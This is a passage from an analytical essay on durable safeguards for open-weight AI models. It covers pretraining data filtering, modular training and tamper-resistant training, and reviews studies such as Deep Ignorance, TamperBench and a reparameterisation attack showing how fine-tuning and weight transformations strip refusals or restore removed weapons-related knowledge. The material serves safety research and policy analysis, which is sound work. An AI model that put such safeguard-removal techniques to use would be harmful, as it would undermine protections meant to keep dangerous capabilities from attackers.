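O'Brien also proposed a way to reduce the harm to science. A developer would pretrain a model on filtered text and then make two versions. The general version would get the usual assistant training and go to more than 99% of users. O'Brien guessed that its knowledge of biology might be good enough for a first-year doctoral student. The developer would train the other version further on the filtered-out material and any other sensitive data, and offer it only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists.

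Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities, and says that training several frontier models on differently filtered text would cost too much. O'Brien's plan avoids most of that expense because both versions share the long first stage of training, but the developer would still have to test and run two models.

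*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) went further and built the separation into a single training run. The company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic, which also supplied computing power. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Training on virology text updates the virology neurons, and changes the general weights less or not at all. Deleting the virology neurons afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology. With four subjects, one run yields 16 possible combinations of abilities.

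They also tested the simpler approach of filtering the text, training a model on what was left, and then adding the sensitive knowledge back in a small set of removable weights. This is close to O'Brien's proposal, and it worked about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, which used a model with 800 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues provided part of the evidence on size that O'Brien had wanted. They trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without virology fell further behind comparable models trained on everything, whether the researchers had used filtering or GRAM. But the larger of these models still predicted virology text better than the smaller ones. Even the largest was tiny by current standards, since Meta's Muse Spark Open has more than 160 times as many parameters. The tests also measured how well the models predicted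 text, which may not match how well they could help with a weapon.

A closed lab could use this method itself, selling the full model to vetted laboratories and the reduced one to everyone else. Open-weight developers would still be free to apply the published method to models they release. This commercial use weakens the objection that durable methods are useless to the lab that pays for them. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that modular training might make open-weight models safer. But the company has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Its record so far partly supports the prediction that closed labs would neglect this work. Anthropic kept supporting the research after deciding against filtering, and it published the results, which this time included tests against an attacker who fine-tunes the model. But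 it has not tried the method at the scale of a product.

### Preparing society instead

A closed lab could spend some of the money on limiting the harm that dangerous models can do. If open models will soon have dangerous abilities whatever the closed labs publish, repairing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines may be better uses of the money. Those measures protect against misuse of any model, including those whose developers ignore the published methods, and against attackers who don't use AI.

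Thinking Machines Lab gives this approach a large role. Before releasing a powerful model, it wants to know whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress. It suggests widening access in stages, with monitored use on the developer's servers and access for vetted defenders before the weights are released. The case is strongest in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Once the makers repair such flaws and users install the updates, an attacker's model can no longer exploit them. Removing hacking knowledge from models would also make defenders' work much harder.

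Biological attacks are harder to defend against. DNA screening can help, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) supports strengthening it. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, models could design DNA fragments that would assemble properly or fragments that evaded screening, but none that did both. Models have improved a great deal since then. Amodei worries that a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

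The industry disagrees about how far to rely on defence. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted testing before release to determine whether this is true for each danger.

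If Amodei is right about biology, defence and durable training work better together, because a method that keeps pandemic-related skills out of open models for even two years gives vaccine makers two more years. For hacking, the resilience objection looks correct, and a lab would probably do more good by finding and fixing software flaws.

The objection gives less reason to think that a closed lab would itself gain more from funding resilience. Vaccine stockpiles and safer public software are also public goods, so a lab that pays for them captures as small a share of the benefit as it would from safer open models. Governments and charities have more reason than a lab to fund them. Resilience does have the advantage that it doesn't depend on open-weight developers adopting anything, although hospitals and companies still have to install the patches.

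### Methods that also serve censors

A method for removing knowledge works on any subject its user chooses. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that governments and companies are already using alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They compare three stages at which someone can control a model. Instructions and filters around a finished model cost little to change, but their effect is superficial. Training after pretraining goes deeper, though users can often undo it. Filtering the pretraining text costs the most and changes the model most fundamentally, because the model cannot produce information it never saw unless someone supplies it later.

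Much of their evidence comes from China, whose rules require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by removing problematic information from their training text and building lists of forbidden keywords. Regulators also reportedly require each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western models trained on censored Chinese text also leave things out when questioned in Simplified Chinese.

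For open models, durability makes this worse. Anyone with the weights can remove a trained refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but they would find it harder to restore a whole body of history that the developer had left out of pretraining. Ball and Hackemann discuss, but don't share, the view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, much as private networks let people get around internet censorship. Tamper-resistance research is an attempt to remove that insurance.

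The objection also applies to classifiers, because a state can order a company to run those too. Ball and Hackemann describe a Chinese chatbot that wrote an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal. But a classifier controls only the service it runs on, and someone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they think models without safeguards would do serious harm. They propose outside audits, standard tests for suppressed information and enough competition that users can choose another model. They acknowledge the counterargument that a government set on censorship has other means, such as banning foreign models. A closed lab could reduce the risk by publishing filters built for weapons-related subjects and describing what they remove, although a skilled engineer could adapt the technique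 to other subjects.

How much this research would help censors is uncertain. Censors often want to hide particular events, and a user can get around that by giving the model an article about them. Restoring the skills needed to make a weapon probably takes far more text and training, so durable filtering should work better against weapons makers than against people looking for a banned fact. It could still help a government that wants to shape how a model treats a whole period of history. The governments most likely to misuse these methods also have developers who already filter for political content and could use some of the same tools to remove weapons-related text.

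## The case that publishing methods will not lead developers to adopt them

Even a free method that works protects nobody until open-weight developers use it. Sceptics expect most developers to ignore it, because using it would lose them customers and bring them almost no benefit.

### Pressure and inconvenience

In October 2021 the staff of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, answered questions on an online forum. One reader asked them to imagine that by 2035 Redwood had built tools that made AI models much safer at hardly any cost in performance, and that too few of the richest labs were using them. What had happened? Buck (2021), in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, answered with a simple rule: labs build aligned models if the pressure on them to use reliable techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. (Buck is Buck Shlegeris,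 then Redwood's chief technology officer.)

Pressure can come from a lab's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers. A method can be very inconvenient even when it does no harm to the model. Buck imagined a safety method that required engineers to write their training code in Haskell, an unusual programming language. A lab would be extremely reluctant to switch because all the existing tools are in Python, even though Haskell isn't fundamentally worse for the job. A method might also require work that a lab is bad at. Buck had the impression that machine-learning researchers underuse techniques that need human labellers because they find working with labellers annoying.

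Buck thought labs might not adopt a safety method because they did not care at all, because they cared somewhat but found it too much trouble, or because it made their models uncompetitive. Buck would have been surprised by total indifference, since basically all the labs of the time seemed to Buck like they could be persuaded to do fairly easy things for safety. Even so, Buck guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk of AI accidents came from cases where researchers more or less had a solution in time but labs did not use it.

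Buck was thinking of a few large labs that might lose control of their own AI. The rule applies just as well to open-weight developers, but the optimism about easy requests may not. These developers are more numerous and spread across several countries, and the main danger is misuse by strangers, which a developer can more easily blame on someone else.

### Why open-weight developers feel little pressure

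Many customers give developers a reason not to adopt durable safeguards. People choose open weights largely because they can alter them, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. Most users have no such aim, but they may still worry that a tamper-resistant model will be harder to adapt to legal drafting or medical notes. That worry is reasonable, because methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning have tended to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency. If a rival offers a similar model without the safeguard, users can easily download that one instead.

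Developers are also rarely held responsible for harm that someone does with a downloaded model. A victim would first have to find out which model the attacker used, and watermarks meant to show which model produced a text can become undetectable after ordinary changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or compression. Even if an investigator identifies the model, its developer can reply that somebody else removed the safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across borders, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, sees some value in somebody being legally responsible after an AI model breaks into a computer. If the model was downloaded, though, the victim may be able to find only the person who ran it, or nobody.

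Bad publicity could make up for some of this, but only if outside researchers are free to look for faults. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to leave good-faith testers alone, and put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

Governments could press developers to adopt the methods, but some may care more about how widely their companies' models spread. If foreign businesses build their products on a country's models, its AI industry gains influence and its rivals lose customers. Artzi thinks current open models undermine America's industrial lead, and a competing government might see that as a success. This is a guess about motives, and a government that feared an attack at home might have different priorities.

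### What free tools change

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is considering a safeguard for its next model. The safeguard would drive away users worth $0.3 million and take $0.2 million of staff time. It would also reduce the chance of a $10 million scandal by one percentage point, which saves the developer $0.1 million in expected blame. The developer gains from adopting the safeguard only if

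$$B > U + S$$

where *B* is the blame it avoids, *U* the value of the users it loses and *S* the cost of staff time. A closed lab then publishes free tools that cut the staff cost to $0.05 million.

| $ million | Without free tools | With free tools | If staff time cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost users | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Staff time | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Blame avoided | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
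| **Net result** | **−0.40** | **−0.25** | **−0.20** |

The free tools save the developer $0.15 million, but it would still lose $0.25 million by adopting the safeguard. Tools that saved more staff time would not close this gap, because users would still leave. With the free tools, the developer would adopt the safeguard only if the lost users were worth less than $0.05 million, or if the safeguard reduced the expected cost of blame by more than $0.35 million. If a scandal costs $10 million, the second condition requires the safeguard to cut the risk of a scandal by more than 3.5 percentage points.

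Free tools matter more to a developer that is already under some pressure. Suppose a law or a large buyer makes going without the safeguard $0.3 million more expensive, which raises the benefit of adopting it to $0.4 million. That is less than the original cost of $0.5 million but more than the $0.35 million cost with free tools. In this example, publishing the tools changes the decision only for developers whose benefit lies between those two costs. The day after giving the rule, Buck said Redwood's research was meant to make techniques cheaper and easier for labs that were already fairly motivated to use them, rather than to increase the pressure.

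The cost of losing users also depends on what rivals do. If every developer adopted the safeguard, users who disliked it would have few places to go, and each developer might lose only $0.03 million from users leaving. With free tools, each would then be $0.02 million better off than if nobody had adopted the safeguard. But any one of them could drop it and win users from all the others, so an informal agreement to keep it probably wouldn't last.

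Research does put a little indirect pressure on developers. Before a cheap method exists, a developer can say that it had no good way to prevent misuse. Once one exists, a journalist or a judge can ask why the developer didn't use it, but only if they know whose model was misused.

### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI, a London startup that develops open-weight models, tried something similar in 2022. On 24 November it released Stable Diffusion 2, an open model that turns text into pictures. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned images. Stability AI removed sexual images from its training data with a detector that scores how likely each image is to be unsafe. It set the cut-off at a score of 0.1, which Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a description of the next version written for Microsoft's customers, labels "conservative".

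The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, reasoned that a model that can draw both children and pornography can combine them, and that a developer cannot monitor what people do with a downloaded copy. He told users that the company "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model", so it had to remove one or the other. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes users who complained that the company had "nerfed" the model and called the change censorship. One argued that the choice should belong to the end user.

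Some users looked for alternatives. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. In *We need a 2.0 Uncensored Model from runwayml!*, written two days after the release, ZeroCool22 (2022) appealed to Runway, which had published version 1.5.

Users were also angry that they could no longer easily imitate particular artists or draw celebrities, which was not a result of the filter. Mostaque told The Verge that Stability AI had not filtered out any artists. The new version used a different component to interpret text, and that component's training data included fewer artists and celebrities. Fortune (2022) likewise attributes only the loss of sexual content to cleaning the training data.

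Version 2.1 came out on 7 December, thirteen days after version 2. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the first filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters", the company wrote. It trained version 2 for another 55,000 steps with the old cut-off, then 155,000 steps with a cut-off of 0.98, which removes only images the detector is almost certain about. Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content while catching fewer harmless pictures by mistake, but it did not say how much sexual material the change let back in.

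The case supports the sceptics in that users' complaints helped to weaken a safety filter in less than two weeks, even though the filter was meant to prevent child abuse images, which hardly anyone defends. But much of what users lost to the filter was ordinary pictures of people. A more accurate filter would have removed fewer of these, and a closed lab could help to build one. In the invented example, that kind of research reduces the $0.3 million in lost users, while free tools for staff do not.

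Mostaque also reassured users that they could undo the filter and put the missing content back. He compared the model to a pizza base that anyone could add toppings to, and one user told the others not to panic because somebody would soon do it. A tamper-resistant version of the model would have taken away that reassurance and probably caused more anger.

A year later, the news article *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) described a Stanford Internet Observatory study that had found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in the LAION index. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI said it had not released, was still the most popular model for making explicit images. "We can't take that back", said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Stability AI said that it hosted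 only filtered versions, and its newer versions made harmful images much harder to produce. The company had loosened its filter but still used one, while people who wanted an unfiltered model kept using an old version.

Google reacted differently to similar data. It had trained its image generator, Imagen, on a LAION dataset, but O'Brien and Hadero report that it decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. Google had a large business to protect and did not depend on open image models for income. A published safeguard might therefore appeal more to a large company that also releases some open weights than to a startup that depends on them.

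Filters for weapons-related biology would probably meet less resistance than Stability AI's filters did, because far fewer people download a model to ask about virology than to draw people. Tamper-resistant training might meet more resistance if it made the model harder to fine-tune for any purpose.

### The precedent of human feedback

Nearly every chatbot developer has voluntarily adopted at least one method that came from safety research, which is training on human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the approach in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules.

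Training on human feedback spread because it made language models much more useful. A model straight from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, and may follow a question with more questions. Human feedback trains it to answer, so a company has reason to use the method even if it has no interest in safety. In 2021, Buck predicted that people with practical needs, rather than alignment researchers, would do most of the later research of this kind, because companies would want better ways to get knowledge out of models as that knowledge grew.

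Some alignment researchers conclude from this history that the field should look for safety methods that also make models more capable. Companies are going to compete on capability anyway, they argue, and a developer who cares only about profit would use such a method to keep up with competitors. A method's alignment tax is what a developer gives up by using it. One way to measure the performance part is in computing power. If a safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original's quality, it needs twice as much computing power, a tax of 100%. A method that makes a model both safer and more capable has a negative tax, though many people had assumed that zero was the best possible result. Another candidate for a negative tax is rewarding a model for each sound step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer, which can make its answers more accurate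 and its work easier to check.

The human-feedback precedent has a weakness, because people reward answers both for being helpful, which makes the model more valuable, and for being harmless, which makes it refuse some requests. A developer who rewarded only helpfulness would probably get a model at least as capable, and some customers would like it better. Even the combined training at first lowered the scores of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, on some question-answering and translation tests. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning.

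A company may not adopt a safety method even if it improves a model's performance, because spending the same money on something else might improve the model's capabilities more.

The safety training that spread so widely was also mostly shallow. Developers adopted training on human feedback because it improved their models' answers, and making refusals hard to remove would not have done that.

### How free software spreads a method

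Training models on human feedback also became easier. At first teams had to write much of the training code themselves, but now they can start from free libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL. A closed lab that wanted others to use its safety methods could release code of similar quality with its paper.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, two MIT researchers, interviewed 23 people in machine learning and found that developers tend to adopt the most usable software tool, even when another is technically more efficient. PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, overtook Google's TensorFlow largely because people found it more intuitive, and TensorFlow later copied its style. By June 2022, 62% of the public code accompanying research papers used PyTorch and 7% used TensorFlow. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also found that companies that sponsor such software gain indirect control over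 the field, partly by choosing the default settings. A lab that sponsored a popular tool for preparing training text could make a weapons filter the default. Developers who had never thought about the matter would then use the filter unless they switched it off.

But data filtering is poorly suited to becoming a standard tool. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell observe that programmers first standardise tasks that are modular, detailed and similar across projects. Calculating how to adjust a network's weights is such a task, but data preparation varies a lot between datasets. When they wrote, no single data tool had become standard, and they thought companies would be much less likely to share software for the largest datasets, which are the ones that matter for pretraining strong models. Tamper-resistant training may be easier to package, because it can start from a finished model and does not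 depend on how the developer collected its text.

Users can also reject a default. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell note that unpopular changes to open-source software are very difficult to make, citing Facebook's failed attempt to change the licence of React, its widely used web-programming library. Free software also makes safeguards easier to remove, because the libraries that help a hospital fine-tune a model on its records work just as well for someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

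### Who would want tamper resistance

Tamper resistance seems to lack the commercial appeal of training on human feedback, which improves a chatbot's answers in ways customers notice at once. Nobody sees when tamper resistance stops a stranger from retraining a copy of the model. Most of the benefit goes to people who will never use the model, while its users bear any loss of quality or flexibility.

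Some methods could still have a selling point. Early value training might make a model more honest and consistent, which customers would like aside from any safety benefit. Filtering might improve a model if the developer replaced the dangerous text with something more useful, though it can easily make a model worse, as Stability AI's first filter did.

Businesses that fine-tune models for innocent purposes have a more direct reason to want durable safety. Casper and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe when released. A bank that trains an open model on its own documents does not want the resulting customer-service assistant to help with fraud. It might well prefer a model whose safety training survives fine-tuning, and a developer could advertise that durability.

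However, the bank needs protection only against accidents. A model could keep its refusals through a week of training on mortgage documents and still lose them if someone fine-tuned it on harmful answers. A developer selling to banks would have little commercial reason to pay for the extra resistance needed to stop a deliberate attacker.

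## How well the methods hold and what they cost to apply

The argument for funding and publishing durable safety training holds only if a method worth publishing exists or soon could. The best current candidate is pretraining data filtering, which usually makes dangerous knowledge harder to restore than defences added to a finished model do. Running a filter takes little computing power, but building a good one takes expertise. Someone with enough of the right text can still undo its effect. Tamper-resistant training would suit more developers because it can start from a finished model, but it has mostly failed when outsiders have tested it.

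### How a filter works

The most detailed public test of filtering training data for open models is *Deep Ignorance*, in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. They screened their main training text, about 410 million web documents, in stages to save money.

The team first built a list of 6,178 technical terms. A large language model picked out terms from about 15,000 research papers on worrying subjects, and the team dropped those that were also common in ordinary biology. Searching documents for these terms takes very little compute. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training text.

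A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then checked the doubtful documents. Nearly all the dangerous examples that experts had collected were scientific papers, so the team used a language model to rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles, to help the classifier recognise the same material in other forms. The classifier scored each passage from 0 to 1, and the filter removed any document with a passage scoring above 0.0105. This low cut-off reduces the risk of missing dangerous text, but it also removes a lot of harmless text.

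The team replaced the removed text with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. They also repeated a little of the filtered models' training text so that every model trained on a total of 550 billion tokens.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science. The team made one version with a strict filter, which removed every document the word list flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder version used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final training stage, so the filter removed only 5% of documents in that stage.

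The team measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, but some of these could be answered correctly without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models could all pick the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question, so the team dropped those 405. They also made a version in which a model rates each of the four answers separately, which makes it harder to guess by comparing them. Random guessing scores 25% in both versions.

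| Filter | Weapons-related, multiple choice | Weapons-related, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Milder | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, the milder filter removed half of the score above chance. Anthropic's filtering experiment removed a third on its own version of the test. Ordinary abilities hardly changed, although the strict filter lowered general knowledge scores by 1.7 points.

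However, these models were weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full biology test. It scored 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model of similar size, scored 72.4%. Filtering that keeps knowledge out of a weak model may not keep it out of one that can infer more from the remaining text.

### How the filtered models stood up to retraining

The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers they had tried to keep out of the training data, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences the team could add after training. The main defence they compared against was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text.

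Filtering also held up under harmless fine-tuning. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subjects. A bank adapting an open model to its own documents would want this kind of durability.

Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented them from answering well. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no defence or combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

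This failure bears on Jerry Wei's argument that filtering matters less once models can look things up. Attackers who can find the right passage can read it themselves, so a model helps them most if it knows what to search for and which results to trust. Human experts search their own fields better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same may hold for language models. They knew of no direct test in large models.

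Filtering also seems to work only for keeping knowledge out of a model. O'Brien's team tested two small models from another group, one of which had been trained on text without toxic and harmful material. That model was only slightly harder than the other to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. The team thinks this is because virology facts come from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help from almost any text. A developer worried about harassment or fraud would therefore get little from a filter.

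The team did not consider 10,000 steps a large number. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands, and later researchers put the computing cost of the whole attack at under $100. The attacker's main difficulty may be finding suitable text. The WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for the instructions a weapons maker would want. Nobody has measured how much harder it would be to collect those instructions.

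### How tamper-resistant training works

A developer who already has a finished model needs a different approach. Tamper-resistant training prepares the weights for an attack by simulating it. Each round of TAR, the best-known version, goes roughly as follows.

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for a while on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the unwanted behaviour the copy has recovered.
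3. Adjust the original weights in the direction that would have made the copy recover less.
4. Train the original on ordinary text as well, so that it stays useful.

Over many rounds, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda \, L_{\text{harm}}\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

where $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated attack. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the model's error on ordinary text, which should be low, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the attacked copy's error on harmful tasks, which should stay high. The number $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance.

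The procedure is expensive because every round includes a small fine-tuning run, and it prepares the model only for attacks like those used in training. Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of attacks. O'Brien's team left TAR out of its comparison because it was costly and delicate to run, and because earlier tests had shown that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities.

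Defences of this kind have done poorly in outside testing. Their developers often report that a model withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when independent researchers attack the same kinds of model, the best defences last only several hundred training steps. Developers tend to test the attacks they already had in mind, so they can miss others that outside researchers look for.

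### Twenty-one models, all of which gave way

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to standardise this testing. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge of, say, chemistry poses little threat. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answered dangerous requests.

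All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. The models with extra defences did little better than the rest. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones.

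Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Careful tuning helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On one model, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82 after a full-strength attack.

The weak attack resembles a business fine-tuning a model on data that contains a few bad examples, so these defences might be worth using against accidents. They offer almost no protection against someone who wants to remove the safeguards. However, *TamperBench* measured refusals and did not test filtered models. A model that has never learned any virology may agree to help with a virus and then get the answer wrong.

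### Does filtering slow an attacker, or only seem to?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) used the *Deep Ignorance* models to challenge the main result on filtering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that the information a model contains at release does not determine how fast it can learn.

In their very small example, a model receives an input $x$, which is either 1 or −1, and should output the same number. It computes $ax$, and its developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which has a slope of −1 at $a = 0$, so a single training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model then always gives the right answer.

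A further complication with large models is that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs but change at very different speeds during training. For example, a model might multiply its input by two weights in turn. Weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as weights of 0.1 and 60, since both pairs multiply to 6. But if training adds 0.1 to the first weight, the product rises by 0.3 with the first pair and by 6 with the second.

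Rosati and colleagues converted the filtered and unfiltered models into equivalent forms of this kind, which takes almost no computing power. They then trained each one on multiple-choice questions from WMDP for 293 steps, three times over, and tested it on 100 questions it had not seen.

| Model | Score on training questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
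| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, in a faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, in a slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The advantage of filtering on the questions the models trained on disappeared once the filtered model was in its faster form. The unfiltered model in its slower form took longer than the filtered model to reach 60%, even though it had learned from all the dangerous text. A model can therefore look resistant under a short attack on its released weights when an attacker could remove much of that resistance with almost no effort.

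The result on the new questions is less clear. The faster form closed about 60% of the gap, and the filtered model still finished 6 points behind. With only 100 questions, a 6-point difference could be due to chance.

The attack also differed greatly from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It trained the model on about 1,200 quiz questions for 293 steps, while *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens of scientific papers and 10,000 steps. A model can't learn a whole field from 1,200 questions, but training on them can raise its quiz score. Rosati and colleagues used the full set of WMDP questions, including the 405 that models can answer without reading the question, so some of the improvement may have come from better guessing.

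Rosati and colleagues say in one place that the earlier results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were expressed, and in another that their conclusion applies to the runs and budget they tested. Their evidence supports the narrower statement. It shows that filtering out dangerous text is not enough to certify a model as tamper-resistant, and that a fair test has to look for the form of the weights that learns fastest. Filtering may still be useful, since they acknowledge that it can slow an attack. Repeating the long attack with scientific papers on both models, each in its fastest-learning form, could settle much of the dispute.

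### Other measurements

Other experiments also suggest that filtered models vary widely in how well they resist relearning what was removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters after removing medical text, a stand-in for a dangerous subject, from their training data. Restoring the knowledge took only 1.5 times as much text after filtering out whole documents as after a standard unlearning method, but 13 times as much after filtering out individual medical words and phrases. Removing only words and phrases also spares more of the harmless text around a dangerous passage.

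*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of leaving viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models were worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, at least at the larger sizes, and about as good with other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance at every size, and Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering was "not durable" against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data. Viral sequences may be easier to collect than a good set of papers on weapons, which would make this a harder test of filtering than most.

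The most encouraging recent result comes from combining filtering with the idea behind tamper-resistant training. Casper and colleagues had suggested that such methods might work better if developers ran them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training text but set some aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on those documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

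With the extra training steps, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, which has about 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The advantage grew with size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters and 4 times at 224 million to nearly 14 times at 521 million. Adding one extra step for every 50 increases training steps by only about 2%. General ability hardly suffered, though the largest model lost somewhat more on biology questions than it would have with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used the learning rate and schedule that restored each model fastest, which partly answers the complaint that researchers test defences against badly tuned attacks.

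In absolute terms, the amounts are small. With filtering alone, the largest model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of 16 research papers. With suppression, it needed 2.1 million, or a few hundred papers. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, mostly because the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can probably improve at that by picking up the style and vocabulary before it has learned many facts. O'Brien's team tested whether the model could answer questions. To compare methods, a developer would need results on a common scale, ideally from a task closer to what an attacker wants to do.

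There is a method worth publishing, and suppression during pretraining may soon improve it. But the language models tested are all much smaller than the open models people now use, and nobody has publicly shown that the results hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Computing power

For a developer that trains its own models, a filter adds little computation. O'Brien's team counted the arithmetic operations and found that their full pipeline added 0.83% to the computation used in training, and a lighter variant added 0.61%. About 70% of the 0.83% went on building the filter: generating examples, labelling documents and training the classifier. Running the finished filter over all the text added only about 0.25%. If a closed lab published a finished filter, an adopter would need only the computation to run it.

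The share should also fall as models grow. Classifying a document takes the same compute whatever the size of the model being trained, while training on that document takes more compute as the number of parameters rises. For a model ten times the size, trained on the same text, the share would be less than 0.1% instead of 0.83%.

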